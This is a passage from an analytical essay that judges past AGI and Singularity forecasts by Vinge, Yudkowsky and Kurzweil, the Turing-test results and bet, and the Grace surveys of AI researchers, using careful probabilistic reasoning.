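An older forecast that Vinge quotes is easier to judge because it gives an event, a deadline and a probability of more than half. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. When the century ended without such a machine, the result favoured a 5% forecast over Good's by more than 1.9 to 1, which is modest but measurable evidence against Good.

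### Yudkowsky's forecasts and targets

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave several dates between 1999 and 2002, when he was in his early twenties, but they answered different questions. In a 1999 mailing-list message headed *Re: Singularity?*, he estimated that AI researchers would take until 2020 without him in charge, and said he would like to have it done by 2005. When he announced *The Plan to Singularity*, a scheme for reaching the Singularity through open-source AI, he gave a target date of 2010, provided work started soon. In an appendix to the plan, he explained why 2005 would be better.

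By January 2001 Yudkowsky expected it sooner. A correspondent recalled that Yudkowsky's date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky replied in the thread *Re: What's in store for 2008?* that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed ridiculously late. He said the date had moved mainly because he had stopped picturing a project for the whole human race and had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers.

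A year later, in *Re: When Singularity?* (2002), he gave a range of 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. He later explained that his real guess was about 2008 to 2015. He had widened it from eight years to sixteen by moving both ends outwards until it no longer seemed very likely that the Singularity would fall outside them.

Yudkowsky's separate date of 2005 was a target, not a forecast. He wrote that he did not "project" a date for the Singularity, but would like it to come in 2005, and thought he had a reasonable chance of achieving this if somebody gave him a hundred million dollars a year. Nobody did, so we can't judge him on the fact that 2005 passed without a Singularity. His 2020 date didn't depend on that funding, because it was for what other researchers would do without him.

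Yudkowsky's range has closed, unlike Vinge's, but how much this counts against him depends on how much probability he put inside it. Suppose another forecaster in 2002 gave only a 5% chance to a Singularity by the end of 2020. If Yudkowsky put 90% inside his range and split the rest equally before and after it, he gave non-arrival by then a 5% chance, and the result favours the other forecaster by 19 to 1. If he put 60% inside, he gave non-arrival a 20% chance, and the result favours the other forecaster by less than 5 to 1. "Not very likely" could mean either. Even the lower ratio is stronger evidence than any so far against Vinge, because Yudkowsky's range ended ten years before Vinge's does.

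### How a range became a year

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, turned forecasts like these into a list of single years. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), he described an observation by Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers, and the dates they gave for this seemed to fall just before they could expect to die.

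Maes gave a talk about it in 1993. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she took everyone she could find who had publicly predicted such copying, and compared each person's date with the year he would turn seventy. Brooks reports that the years matched in every case. But Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how she chose the people or how close the matches were.

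Kelly and a researcher therefore collected all the predictions of the Singularity they could find. Kelly defined the Maes-Garreau Point, named partly after the journalist Joel Garreau, as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. He proposed a law that most favourable predictions about technology fall before that point. Possible reasons were wishful thinking and the difficulty people have imagining the world after their own death, which leads them to place whatever they can imagine before it.

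Kelly's list gave 2005 as Yudkowsky's forecast. That year was both the first in Yudkowsky's range and his target, and Kelly gave no references to show which he had used, but neither was a forecast in itself. A reader in 2007 would have concluded that Yudkowsky had been wrong for two years, even though the years he thought most likely had not yet begun. Kelly also gave 2004 for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had spread his probability over the whole century and beyond.

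Kelly's result was also weaker than his law. He found that in half of the cases, and particularly in predictions from the previous fifty years, people expected the Singularity before they died, assuming they lived to be 100. The other half fell outside that lifespan, even though a forty-year-old could name any of the next sixty years and still be within it.

Maes had made a stronger claim, that the dates fall just before the forecaster's death. Yudkowsky's date of 2005 is evidence against that claim but supports the weaker one, that the dates fall within the forecaster's lifetime. He was about twenty in 1999, so he could expect to live for decades after 2005. Most young people who expect the Singularity at any time this century would help confirm Kelly's law, whatever their reasons.

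### Ninety-five predictions, one year each

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested such claims on a larger set of 257 predictions about AI. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, had collected them from literature published since 1950. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI that could match human thinking.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, rounded down, or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance. For a group of experts, he used the median expert's year. If people predicted something either more advanced or less advanced than human-level AI and gave no other date, he used their date without adjusting it. He had to decide case by case whether a phrase such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

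Taking the midpoint of a range is fairer than taking the earliest year. It turns Yudkowsky's 2005 to 2020 into 2012. But the midpoint is the median only if the forecaster thinks the two halves of the range are equally likely. Vinge's 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017, which was 24 years away when he wrote. His "thirty years" becomes 2023 if it is a deadline, or 2008 if it is a range that starts in 1993. The same essay can therefore give a forecast of 15, 24 or 30 years, depending on which phrase is used and how it is read.

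This affects one of the main findings, about the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Vinge's prediction falls in this cluster if we use his range, and just outside it on either reading of "thirty years".

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but there were too few predictions to reveal anything but a large difference. The gap between the two shares is about 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10, so it would have had to be around 20 points to stand out from chance. The experts' disagreement with one another is better evidence that they lacked special insight. Their predictions were often fifty years apart, so many of them had to be wrong by decades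 whenever AI arrived.

There are also good reasons to expect experts to do badly at this task. Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological research showing that experts do best when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. People who predict when human-level AI will arrive have neither advantage.

Armstrong and Sotala rejected the claim about lifetimes. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps between predicted date and expected death had been spread evenly over fifty years, about 20% of the predictions would have fallen within that window anyway.

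*The Maes-Garreau Law*, a later analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, applied a different test to a newer version of the same data. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they turned eighty, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a seventy-year-old a wait of ten, so age and predicted wait would have a correlation of −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts acknowledged that some other influence could be hiding a real effect.

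The group also noticed that Maes and the later researchers had studied different events. Copying a mind into a computer might save a person from death, and so might a Singularity, but human-level AI alone would not. Wishful thinking could therefore affect predictions of mind copying or a Singularity without affecting predictions of human-level AI. Vinge and Yudkowsky were predicting a Singularity, so the negative result is somewhat less reassuring about their dates than it looks.

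### Borrowing a record from other people

Since no one has a track record of predicting AGI, one could judge a forecaster by the record of people who made similar predictions. Insurers do this with new drivers. They don't know how a particular eighteen-year-old drives, so they set her premium according to the accidents of other eighteen-year-olds. This works for insurers because they have seen thousands of drivers, and most of those drivers' accidents were unrelated to one another.

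Predictions of human-level AI are different because they all concern the same event. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 whose dates had already passed, and every one had failed. Those failures all follow from the single fact that human-level AI had not arrived by 2012. A careful forecaster who gave 1990 as her median and a crank who was certain of 1990 would both be on the list, so we cannot use it to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

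Armstrong and Sotala also found that the failed predictions put AI about as far in the future as the others did. They took this as a sign that recent forecasters might be making the same mistakes. The similar waiting times across decades could come from a bad habit, or from a belief that AI has the same chance of arriving every year.

The class is still useful. If a third of people say "about twenty years" whatever their evidence, hearing one more person say it should hardly change our minds. Armstrong and Sotala's advice to be much less certain about any AI date is sound for this reason, and because the experts disagreed so widely. The advice applies equally to late dates, because in 2012 a forecaster who predicted 2060 had no better record to point to than one who predicted 2030.

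Anyone who judges a forecast by the track record of similar forecasters must choose which forecasters count as similar. Yudkowsky could count as an expert, an amateur, a believer in the Singularity, or a young man planning his own project. His date of 2008 was seven years away when he gave it, so it falls outside the cluster at 16 to 25 years.

The most informative of these classes may be people planning their own projects. Armstrong and Sotala note that project managers often estimate completion dates well as long as they are not directly involved. Projects finish all the time, and largely independently of one another, so this class has a track record of the kind AI predictions lack. In 2001 Yudkowsky moved his date earlier mainly because he thought he could build the AI himself, and experience with other projects gives good reason to expect delay in such a plan. That experience is much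 weaker evidence about his estimate of 2020 for other people's work, or about Vinge's range, which rested on a worldwide hardware trend.

### Do early misses count against later forecasts?

By 2022 Yudkowsky, a leading voice on the dangers of AI, had begun to say publicly that it was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel (2022), a researcher in AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that readers should not trust this estimate more than those of other intelligent people who had long thought about the subject. He said that Yudkowsky had a mixed record at best and tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence.

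Two of Garfinkel's examples were forecasts that had passed their dates. Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, "no later than 2010", and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team's AI to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel's other examples were more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement making a breakthrough that would let an AI rewrite itself and soon overtake humanity. AI has since advanced through huge amounts of computing power and data, which Garfinkel thought fitted Hanson's side better. He acknowledged that Hanson had also been wrong, having praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.

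Garfinkel called his own list cherry-picked and said a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would eventually want to correct something in the list. Examples chosen because they looked bad cannot show that Yudkowsky's forecasts tended to be too early. Even without that problem, two events would prove little, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 1 in 4 chance of seeing both arrive after her median dates.

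The forecasts are therefore better evidence of overconfidence than of a lean, but only if Yudkowsky held them firmly. He called the AI date "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding, which suggests a good deal of doubt. He seems to have been surer about nanotechnology. That belief guided years of his work, since the institute he co-founded originally aimed to build a friendly superintelligence before nanotechnology could destroy the world. He also wrote that the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology was a virtual certainty, so he was probably not just guarding against a danger he considered unlikely.

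Several people objected that Garfinkel was digging up the opinions of a twenty-year-old. Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he does not share. One critic compared the exercise to holding someone's school essays against them. Garfinkel answered that few people that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. He also thought the old belief closely resembled the current one about AI.

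Yudkowsky's disavowal matters, though the forecast remains on the record. If he had stood by his old methods and blamed bad luck, we would have more reason to expect the same mistakes again. He later wrote that hardly anyone he knew of was putting probability distributions on such things in 1999, and that he had been plainly wrong in a way that let him notice. But he repeated the range of 2005 to 2020 in January 2002, just after the period the disavowal covers.

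In another reply, a commenter accepted that Yudkowsky was overconfident but denied that this was a reason to give him less attention. The commenter argued that people who break new ground will have mixed records, that those with clean records have often made no large claims, and that readers should lower Yudkowsky's stated probabilities but still take his ideas very seriously. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but said this was separate from whether his probabilities were accurate. Someone dividing money between AI safety and pandemic prevention needs to know whether the risk from AI is closer to 5% or 99%.

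Both can be right, because they are answering different questions. An original thinker is a good source of possibilities to consider, and his record on dates has little bearing on that. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not done enough to show how a poor record should be weighed against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insight, but he still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

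Garfinkel also used old forecasts, mainly about when a technology would arrive, to argue that readers should discount an estimate of what AI will do once it is here. Someone can be decades too early about a technology and still be right about its dangers. To connect the two, Garfinkel needs to show a general habit of overconfidence, and two resolved examples from one short period of Yudkowsky's life are only limited evidence of one.

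Yudkowsky's early dates bear directly on any new date he might give, but he has largely stopped giving dates. He has written that naming particular years harms clear thinking, and that any probabilities he put into words might be worse than his intuitions. This keeps him from repeating his 2001 mistake, but it also means nobody can use later dates to check whether he has corrected it.

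## Kurzweil's dates and his record of earlier predictions

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, has attached dates to hundreds of predictions about technology since the 1980s. Many of those dates have passed, so people can check his record far more thoroughly than Vinge's or Yudkowsky's. The dates of his two best-known predictions, human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, are still ahead.

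### What he expects in 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's standard for human-level AI is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with people and a computer and tries to pick out the computer. He uses "the Singularity" to mean the merger of human and machine intelligence.

Kurzweil has kept to 2029 for more than a quarter of a century. The publisher of *The Singularity is Nearer* traces the date to two of his earlier books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity is Near* (2005). In 1990 he was less definite and expected a computer to pass a demanding version of the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. The 2029 date falls in the first fifth of that range.

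Both dates come from trends in computing. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, charts how much computing a dollar has bought since the US census of 1890. He finds that the amount has grown exponentially and that the growth itself has sped up. He expects this to continue because engineers who reach the limits of one kind of hardware look for another, as they did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

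Kurzweil then uses the curve to estimate when computers will reach the processing power of a human brain. In 1999, he expected a $1,000 computer to get there between 2020 and 2025, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*. He also thought that scanners would be able to map the whole brain by then, and that programmers could then copy its methods.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* explains that Kurzweil places the Singularity in 2045 because he expects new hardware to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today by then. AI Impacts can't see why anything in particular should happen at that point, or why the changes he expects in the early 2030s would not already transform the world. The date depends heavily on the choice of a billion. A billionfold increase takes about thirty doublings and a millionfold increase about twenty, so if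 capacity doubled every year, a threshold of a million would bring the Singularity forward to 2035. Kurzweil's 2029 date is easier to test because it refers to something a machine either can or cannot do.

### From 86% correct to 7%

In 2010 Kurzweil graded the 147 predictions for 2009 that he counted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or a few years. He added the first two groups to get a success rate of 86%. In an earlier grading, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had counted only 108 predictions in the book and passed 102.

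Stuart Armstrong, who had analysed the 95 dated AI predictions with Sotala, looked for graders with less at stake. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he divided the book's description of 2009 into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to mark each one true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Nine volunteers worked with him directly, and a second group worked through Youtopia, a volunteering website.

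In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019. He called for volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* and asked them to rate 105 statements, in random order, using the same five grades. 34 people returned their answers.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded Kurzweil's predictions alone and more strictly. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu (2022) used a Wikipedia list of predictions spanning several decades. One of Kurzweil's business partners had cited the same list in support of the 86% figure. Luu counted 4 correct predictions out of 59, or 7 out of 62 if he included some doubtful cases.

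The table compares the gradings. The percentages for the 2020 grading come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* and add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.

| Grader | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Undecided or partly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
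| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |
| Luu, several decades | 59 | 7% | – | 93% |

### Why Kurzweil's score is so much higher

Kurzweil defends his "essentially correct" grade with a scene from a film he made, in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He concedes that he would then lose a bet on 2029, but says his vision would still be essentially right, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. This is a fair answer to someone who says a machine will never pass, but a grade that counts a four-year miss as essentially correct can't show whether his dates run a few years early.

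But this leniency explains little of the gap. Without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, his score would still be 78%, almost twice the score Armstrong's nine volunteers gave him.

Most of the difference comes from how the graders read his words. Kurzweil predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct partly because people carried phones and music players in their pockets. He marked "most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. For his prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, he counted the printer on the desk and treated a chip with several processors as several computers. According to a note in *Kurzweil's predictions*, an earlier check of ten randomly chosen predictions, he had resolved nearly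 every ambiguous clause in his own favour.

His graders may have erred in the other direction. One reader of Armstrong's results suggested that volunteers might not know about the newest gadgets, while Kurzweil might overestimate how widespread they were. People can also honestly disagree about whether a vague prediction came true. The two groups of volunteers differed by 12 percentage points on the same 172 statements, so there is no single outside score to compare with Kurzweil's.

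The scores also depend on how a grader divides up the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. In his instructions, also titled *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong told graders not to penalise predictions for being trivial, so "computers will get faster" would count as a success. Luu found that Kurzweil's few correct predictions tended to be safe ones, for example that the economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants would be widely used by 2019.

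Luu also objected to Armstrong's percentages because they add up votes even though many volunteers skipped questions. In the 2013 grading, one person graded all 172 predictions, another graded 68% of them, and everyone else graded fewer than half. Luu therefore preferred averaging the grades for each prediction. In the 2020 data, only 3 of the 105 averages round to "true".

The objection is sound for 2013 but weaker for 2020, when 24 of the 34 volunteers graded every prediction. Averaging also has a drawback, because it pulls disputed predictions towards the middle. When averaged, only 32 of the 105 predictions (30%) round to "false", although 52% of the individual votes were "false". Quoting the 3 without the 32 makes Kurzweil look worse than the averages do.

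### What the failures say about a lean

If a forecaster predicts that something will be common by 2009, a grader marks the prediction correct if it is already common in 2001 and wrong if it becomes common in 2015. This kind of grading can show that a forecaster's dates tend to be too early, but not that they tend to be too late. In his first book, for example, Kurzweil said a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. It happened in 1997, and he counts the prediction as a success.

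Kurzweil attached no probabilities to his dates, so they yield no PIT values and nobody can settle whether he meant each year as his median. If he did, the nine volunteers' verdict on his predictions for 2009, with 42% right and 46% wrong, would be close to ideal, and only the verdict on 2019 would suggest that his dates ran early. But he claims 86% success, so he is presumably offering his dates as much better than even bets.

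The failures are not independent either. The 2020 graders were unanimous on only five predictions, and they judged all five false. All five were about virtual reality, such as three-dimensional phone calls and convincing artificial touch. They probably reflect one misjudgement, counted five times in the percentages.

### Late, or wrong in kind

We can measure how early Kurzweil's dates are only from predictions that came true after the year he gave. A prediction that was wrong about what would happen, rather than when, has no delay to measure. For example, he expected carbon nanotube chips to be standard by 2019, but in 2020 manufacturers still used silicon and showed no sign of changing. This error counts against his understanding of the technology, but it doesn't show whether his other dates are five years early or twenty.

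The clearest example of a forecast that ran late is Kurzweil's prediction that a top supercomputer would perform 20 million billion operations per second in 2009. The fastest machine in 2010 ran at about an eighth of that speed, and IBM had announced a machine with the full speed for 2012, a delay of three years on a ten-year forecast.

Translating telephones are harder to date. Kurzweil expected them to be in common use by 2009 and marked himself correct because the first phone apps appeared that year. Luu thought the technology hopeless in 2010 and still poor in 2022. Another reader, commenting on Armstrong's results in 2020, thought translation apps and speech transcription had become good enough only in the previous few years. On that view, they came about ten years late for Kurzweil's 2009 predictions but roughly on time for his similar predictions for 2019.

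Some of Kurzweil's predictions came true by accident. He said that most meetings would be remote by 2019, and a reader pointed out that the pandemic made this true in 2020. The technology had been ready for years, so we can't judge his forecasting by the one-year delay.

Others have not come true and may never do so. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Luu reports that by 2016 he had moved this to 2029, so in 15 years the predicted date had slipped by 18, from 2011 to 2029. Luu also found that Kurzweil had exaggerated the rate at which life expectancy was already rising. He put it at almost half a year per year, when it was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. The prediction is now at least 15 years overdue, and nobody knows whether it will come true later or not at all.

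### Correcting 2029 for past delays

There are two simple ways to use a past delay to correct the 2029 date. One is to add the same number of years. The other is to stretch the whole wait in proportion, which makes sense if he expects everything to happen too fast by the same factor. He gave the date in 1999, thirty years ahead, so the stretched date is

$$1999+30\times\frac{\text{actual wait}}{\text{forecast wait}}.$$

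Some readers of the gradings have suggested that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were mostly true by 2019. Nobody seems to have tested this carefully, but if it is right, what he expected to take ten years took twenty. Adding ten years would move his date for human-level AI from 2029 to 2039, while doubling the wait would move it to 2059. We cannot tell from the 2009 predictions which correction to use, because nearly all of them were for ten years ahead, where both corrections give the same date. His predictions for 2019 could help, since they should be mostly true in 2029 under the first correction and in 2039 under the second.

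Personal computers suggest a longer delay. Kurzweil expected that in 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 in that year's money would perform 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for the brain. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a post on a personal blog, compared this with a desktop computer that cost over $10,000 and performed about 11 trillion. The post put the shortfall at about a thousandfold, though its figures give about 1,800. If speed for a given price doubles every two years, closing that gap takes nearly 22 years, to about 2041. The comparison is rough, since the brain does not perform calculations in the sense that a chip does.

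| Past prediction | His date | Arrival | 2029 with the same delay added | 2029 with the wait stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer beats chess champion | 1998 | 1997 | 2028 | 2025 |
| 20-million-billion-operation supercomputer | 2009 | 2012 | 2032 | 2038 |
| Predictions for 2009 as a group | 2009 | 2019, if the readers are right | 2039 | 2059 |
| Brain-speed personal computer | 2019 | about 2041, projected | 2051 | 2062 |

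(The chess forecast appeared in 1990, so an eight-year wait took seven.)

The corrected dates range from 2025 to 2062, so the correction depends mostly on which past predictions one chooses. The table also leaves out predicted developments that have not happened, such as the gains in life expectancy, and including them would push the average later.

Still, the prediction in the table closest to AI came true slightly early, and the worst delay was in cheap hardware. The reader who commented in 2020 similarly thought Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did much better on software. For instance, Kurzweil expected neural networks to be in wide use by 2019, which few people would have believed in 1999. One chess match and a reader's impression are weak evidence, but they count against applying the hardware delay to AI.

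Kurzweil derived his AI date from the falling price of computing. If the two were linked as he thought, a thousandfold shortfall in the power of personal computers should have delayed human-level AI by a decade or more. But AI companies trained large models on many chips in data centres, without needing personal computers as fast as the brain, and the models learned from huge quantities of text rather than by copying a map of the brain. Kurzweil's AI date could therefore turn out to be about right even though much of his argument for it was wrong. His hardware errors bear more directly on his 2045 date, which he defines by the power of hardware.

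AI progress since 2020 is the main reason to doubt the longer corrections. Someone who doubled Kurzweil's waiting times in 2019 would have predicted that AI would pass the Turing test in 2059, but an AI system has since passed a version of it.

### The 2025 Turing test

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. In each game, an interrogator chatted by text with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. An interrogator guessing at random would choose the AI half the time.

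OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than that. When it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given similar instructions, 56% of the time. The experiment also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were not just guessing. They could recognise this weak imitation, choosing it only 23% of the time.

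The persona instructions made a large difference, since GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games without them. The interrogators also made the test fairly easy. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The few who said something strange, or tried a known trick for making a model ignore its instructions, were right most often.

### The bet with Kapor

In 2002, Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass a much harder version of the test by the end of 2029. The rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) require three judges to interview a computer and three people by text message. Each judge spends two hours with each of the four, whereas the median game in Jones and Bergen's study had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

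At least two of the three judges must say that the computer is human. The judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must also equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

If each judge had a 73% chance of being fooled, independently of the others, the computer would fool at least two of them with probability

$$3(0.73)^2-2(0.73)^3\approx 82\%.$$

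If we use the 36% that GPT-4.5 scored without its persona, the figure falls to about 30%. These numbers only illustrate how the majority rule works. Judges with two hours would catch more mistakes, and they can call all four candidates human, whereas Jones and Bergen's interrogators had to choose which of two was human.

Even a perfect imitation of a person would often fail the ranking test. If the fourth candidate were another person, and the judges could only rank the four at random, that person would pass 56% of the time. Each session includes at least three trials, but the published rules do not say how many the computer must pass. If the trials were independent, the extra person would have a 92% chance of passing at least one of three and an 18% chance of passing all three. A committee with one member for each side and a neutral third must write the detailed procedures, and the number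 of passes it requires could decide the bet.

Kurzweil has been stricter about the bet than about his own predictions. In 2014, contest organisers announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and did not claim victory. He expected a long period of doubtful claims before a real pass.

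Other forecasters have come to think he will probably win. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a Metaculus question, stood at 85% in October 2025, with 525 participants. A related question, about a long test with well-informed judges who try to expose the machine, had a median of May 2029. If these forecasters are right, 2029 needs little correction as a date for passing a Turing test. Human-level AI in the wider sense other forecasters use could still come later, because a machine can imitate a person in conversation without being able to do most of that person's work.

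The bet appears to be still open. In April 2026 a copy of its page, Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), named no winner and still said the money would go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor won and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil won. Any committee member can call for a session before 2029 but must find the money for it. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, does not have to hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029, so the bet could stay open for years after a machine is good enough for Kurzweil to win.

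## Surveys of AI researchers, whose dates depend on the question

Most AI researchers have never published a forecast date, so surveys are the main way to learn what they expect. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has surveyed them four times since 2016, using nearly the same questions. In 2023 the researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047, and an even chance that machines would be able to do every job by 2116. They can look fairly bold or extremely cautious, depending on which date is quoted.

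### From thousands of answers to one curve

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the surveys of 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, they wrote to people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI research venues, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. They offered payment and gave few hints about the topic to avoid hearing mainly from people with strong views about the future of AI. About 15% of those contacted, or 2,778 people, took part.

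Half of the participants received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take for an event to become that likely. The other half received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability that the event would happen within each. Both versions produced three points on each person's curve of probability over time.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late years, to each person's three points. For each year, they then averaged everyone's fitted probability that the event would have happened by then. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

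A survey's headline date, the year when the average probability reaches 50%, can differ from the date a typical researcher would give. Suppose three researchers put the probability of transformative AI by 2040 at 90%, 35% and 25%. The average is 50%, so the headline date is 2040, although two of the three think arrival by then is unlikely.

The gamma distribution also assumes that the event will eventually happen, which some researchers may reject. If a researcher gives an event less than a 50% chance within fifty years and isn't asked about longer periods, the shape of the curve determines that researcher's median. This matters more for 2116, which was 93 years away, than for 2047.

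### Every task or every occupation

The two dates come from two definitions. High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour exists when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, participants were asked to think about what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

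An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one large task. Once machines can do every task, no occupation should be left that they cannot do. For any year *t*, coherent answers would therefore satisfy

$$P(\text{every occupation by } t)\ \ge\ P(\text{every task by } t).$$

The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

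The survey's definition of full automation of labour explicitly excludes adoption. Sarma and colleagues' RAND report offers the explanation that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which is true under many definitions but not this one. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, suggests that participants may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even after machines could do everything better. The instruction about jury service should have ruled this out, but some participants may have overlooked it.

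Another difference is that only the question about tasks told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expects a war or a collapse could consistently give a later date for occupations, but the expected disruption would have to be severe. According to 80,000 Hours, the researchers gave full automation of labour a 20% chance by 2079, so they gave it no more than that by 2047. If *q* is the chance of a major disruption before 2047, coherence requires

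$$0.20\ \ge\ (1-q)\times 0.50,$$

which means that *q* must be at least 60%. The researchers would have to think it more likely than not that a disaster would derail science within 24 years.

The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before giving a date for all occupations, participants had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who answers a general question about tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

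In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought participants had avoided working out what their answers implied. He asked whether they really expected people to have AI that could do everything better and then "sit on that for several generations". The median participant in the same survey gave about even odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. That is hard to reconcile with a wait of 69 years between the two events.

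### Asking for a year or a probability

Even when the definition stays the same, the date depends on how the question is asked. Participants asked to name a year gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities gave it an even chance within 34 years. The difference was in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

Grace and colleagues also derived a date indirectly. They asked participants how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then projected that rate of progress forward. The table lists this date beside the direct answers.

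| What the 2023 participants estimated | Years away | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, naming a year | 17 | 2040 |
| Every task, from progress in their own area | 19 | 2042 |
| Every task, both direct forms combined | 24 | 2047 |
| Every task, giving probabilities | 34 | 2057 |
| Every occupation, both direct forms combined | 93 | 2116 |

(The 19 years is the median time to human level in a participant's own area, so it is only roughly comparable with the rest.)

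Most AGI forecasts made in 2023 would look late next to the first row and early next to the last. The other judgement-based forecasts that Grace and colleagues collected had medians from 2039 to 2060. The 2047 date falls within that range, and 2116 is later than all of them.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the survey by combining the answers about tasks and occupations into one distribution. It gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and recommends quoting both points instead of a single median, which gives readers a better idea of the uncertainty. But a journalist could accurately report the same survey as giving either an even chance by 2047 or only a 20% chance by 2048.

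### From 2061 to 2042

Grace's surveys also show how much AI researchers' forecast dates have changed. The 2016 reply rate comes from a comparison by the writer Scott Alexander in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

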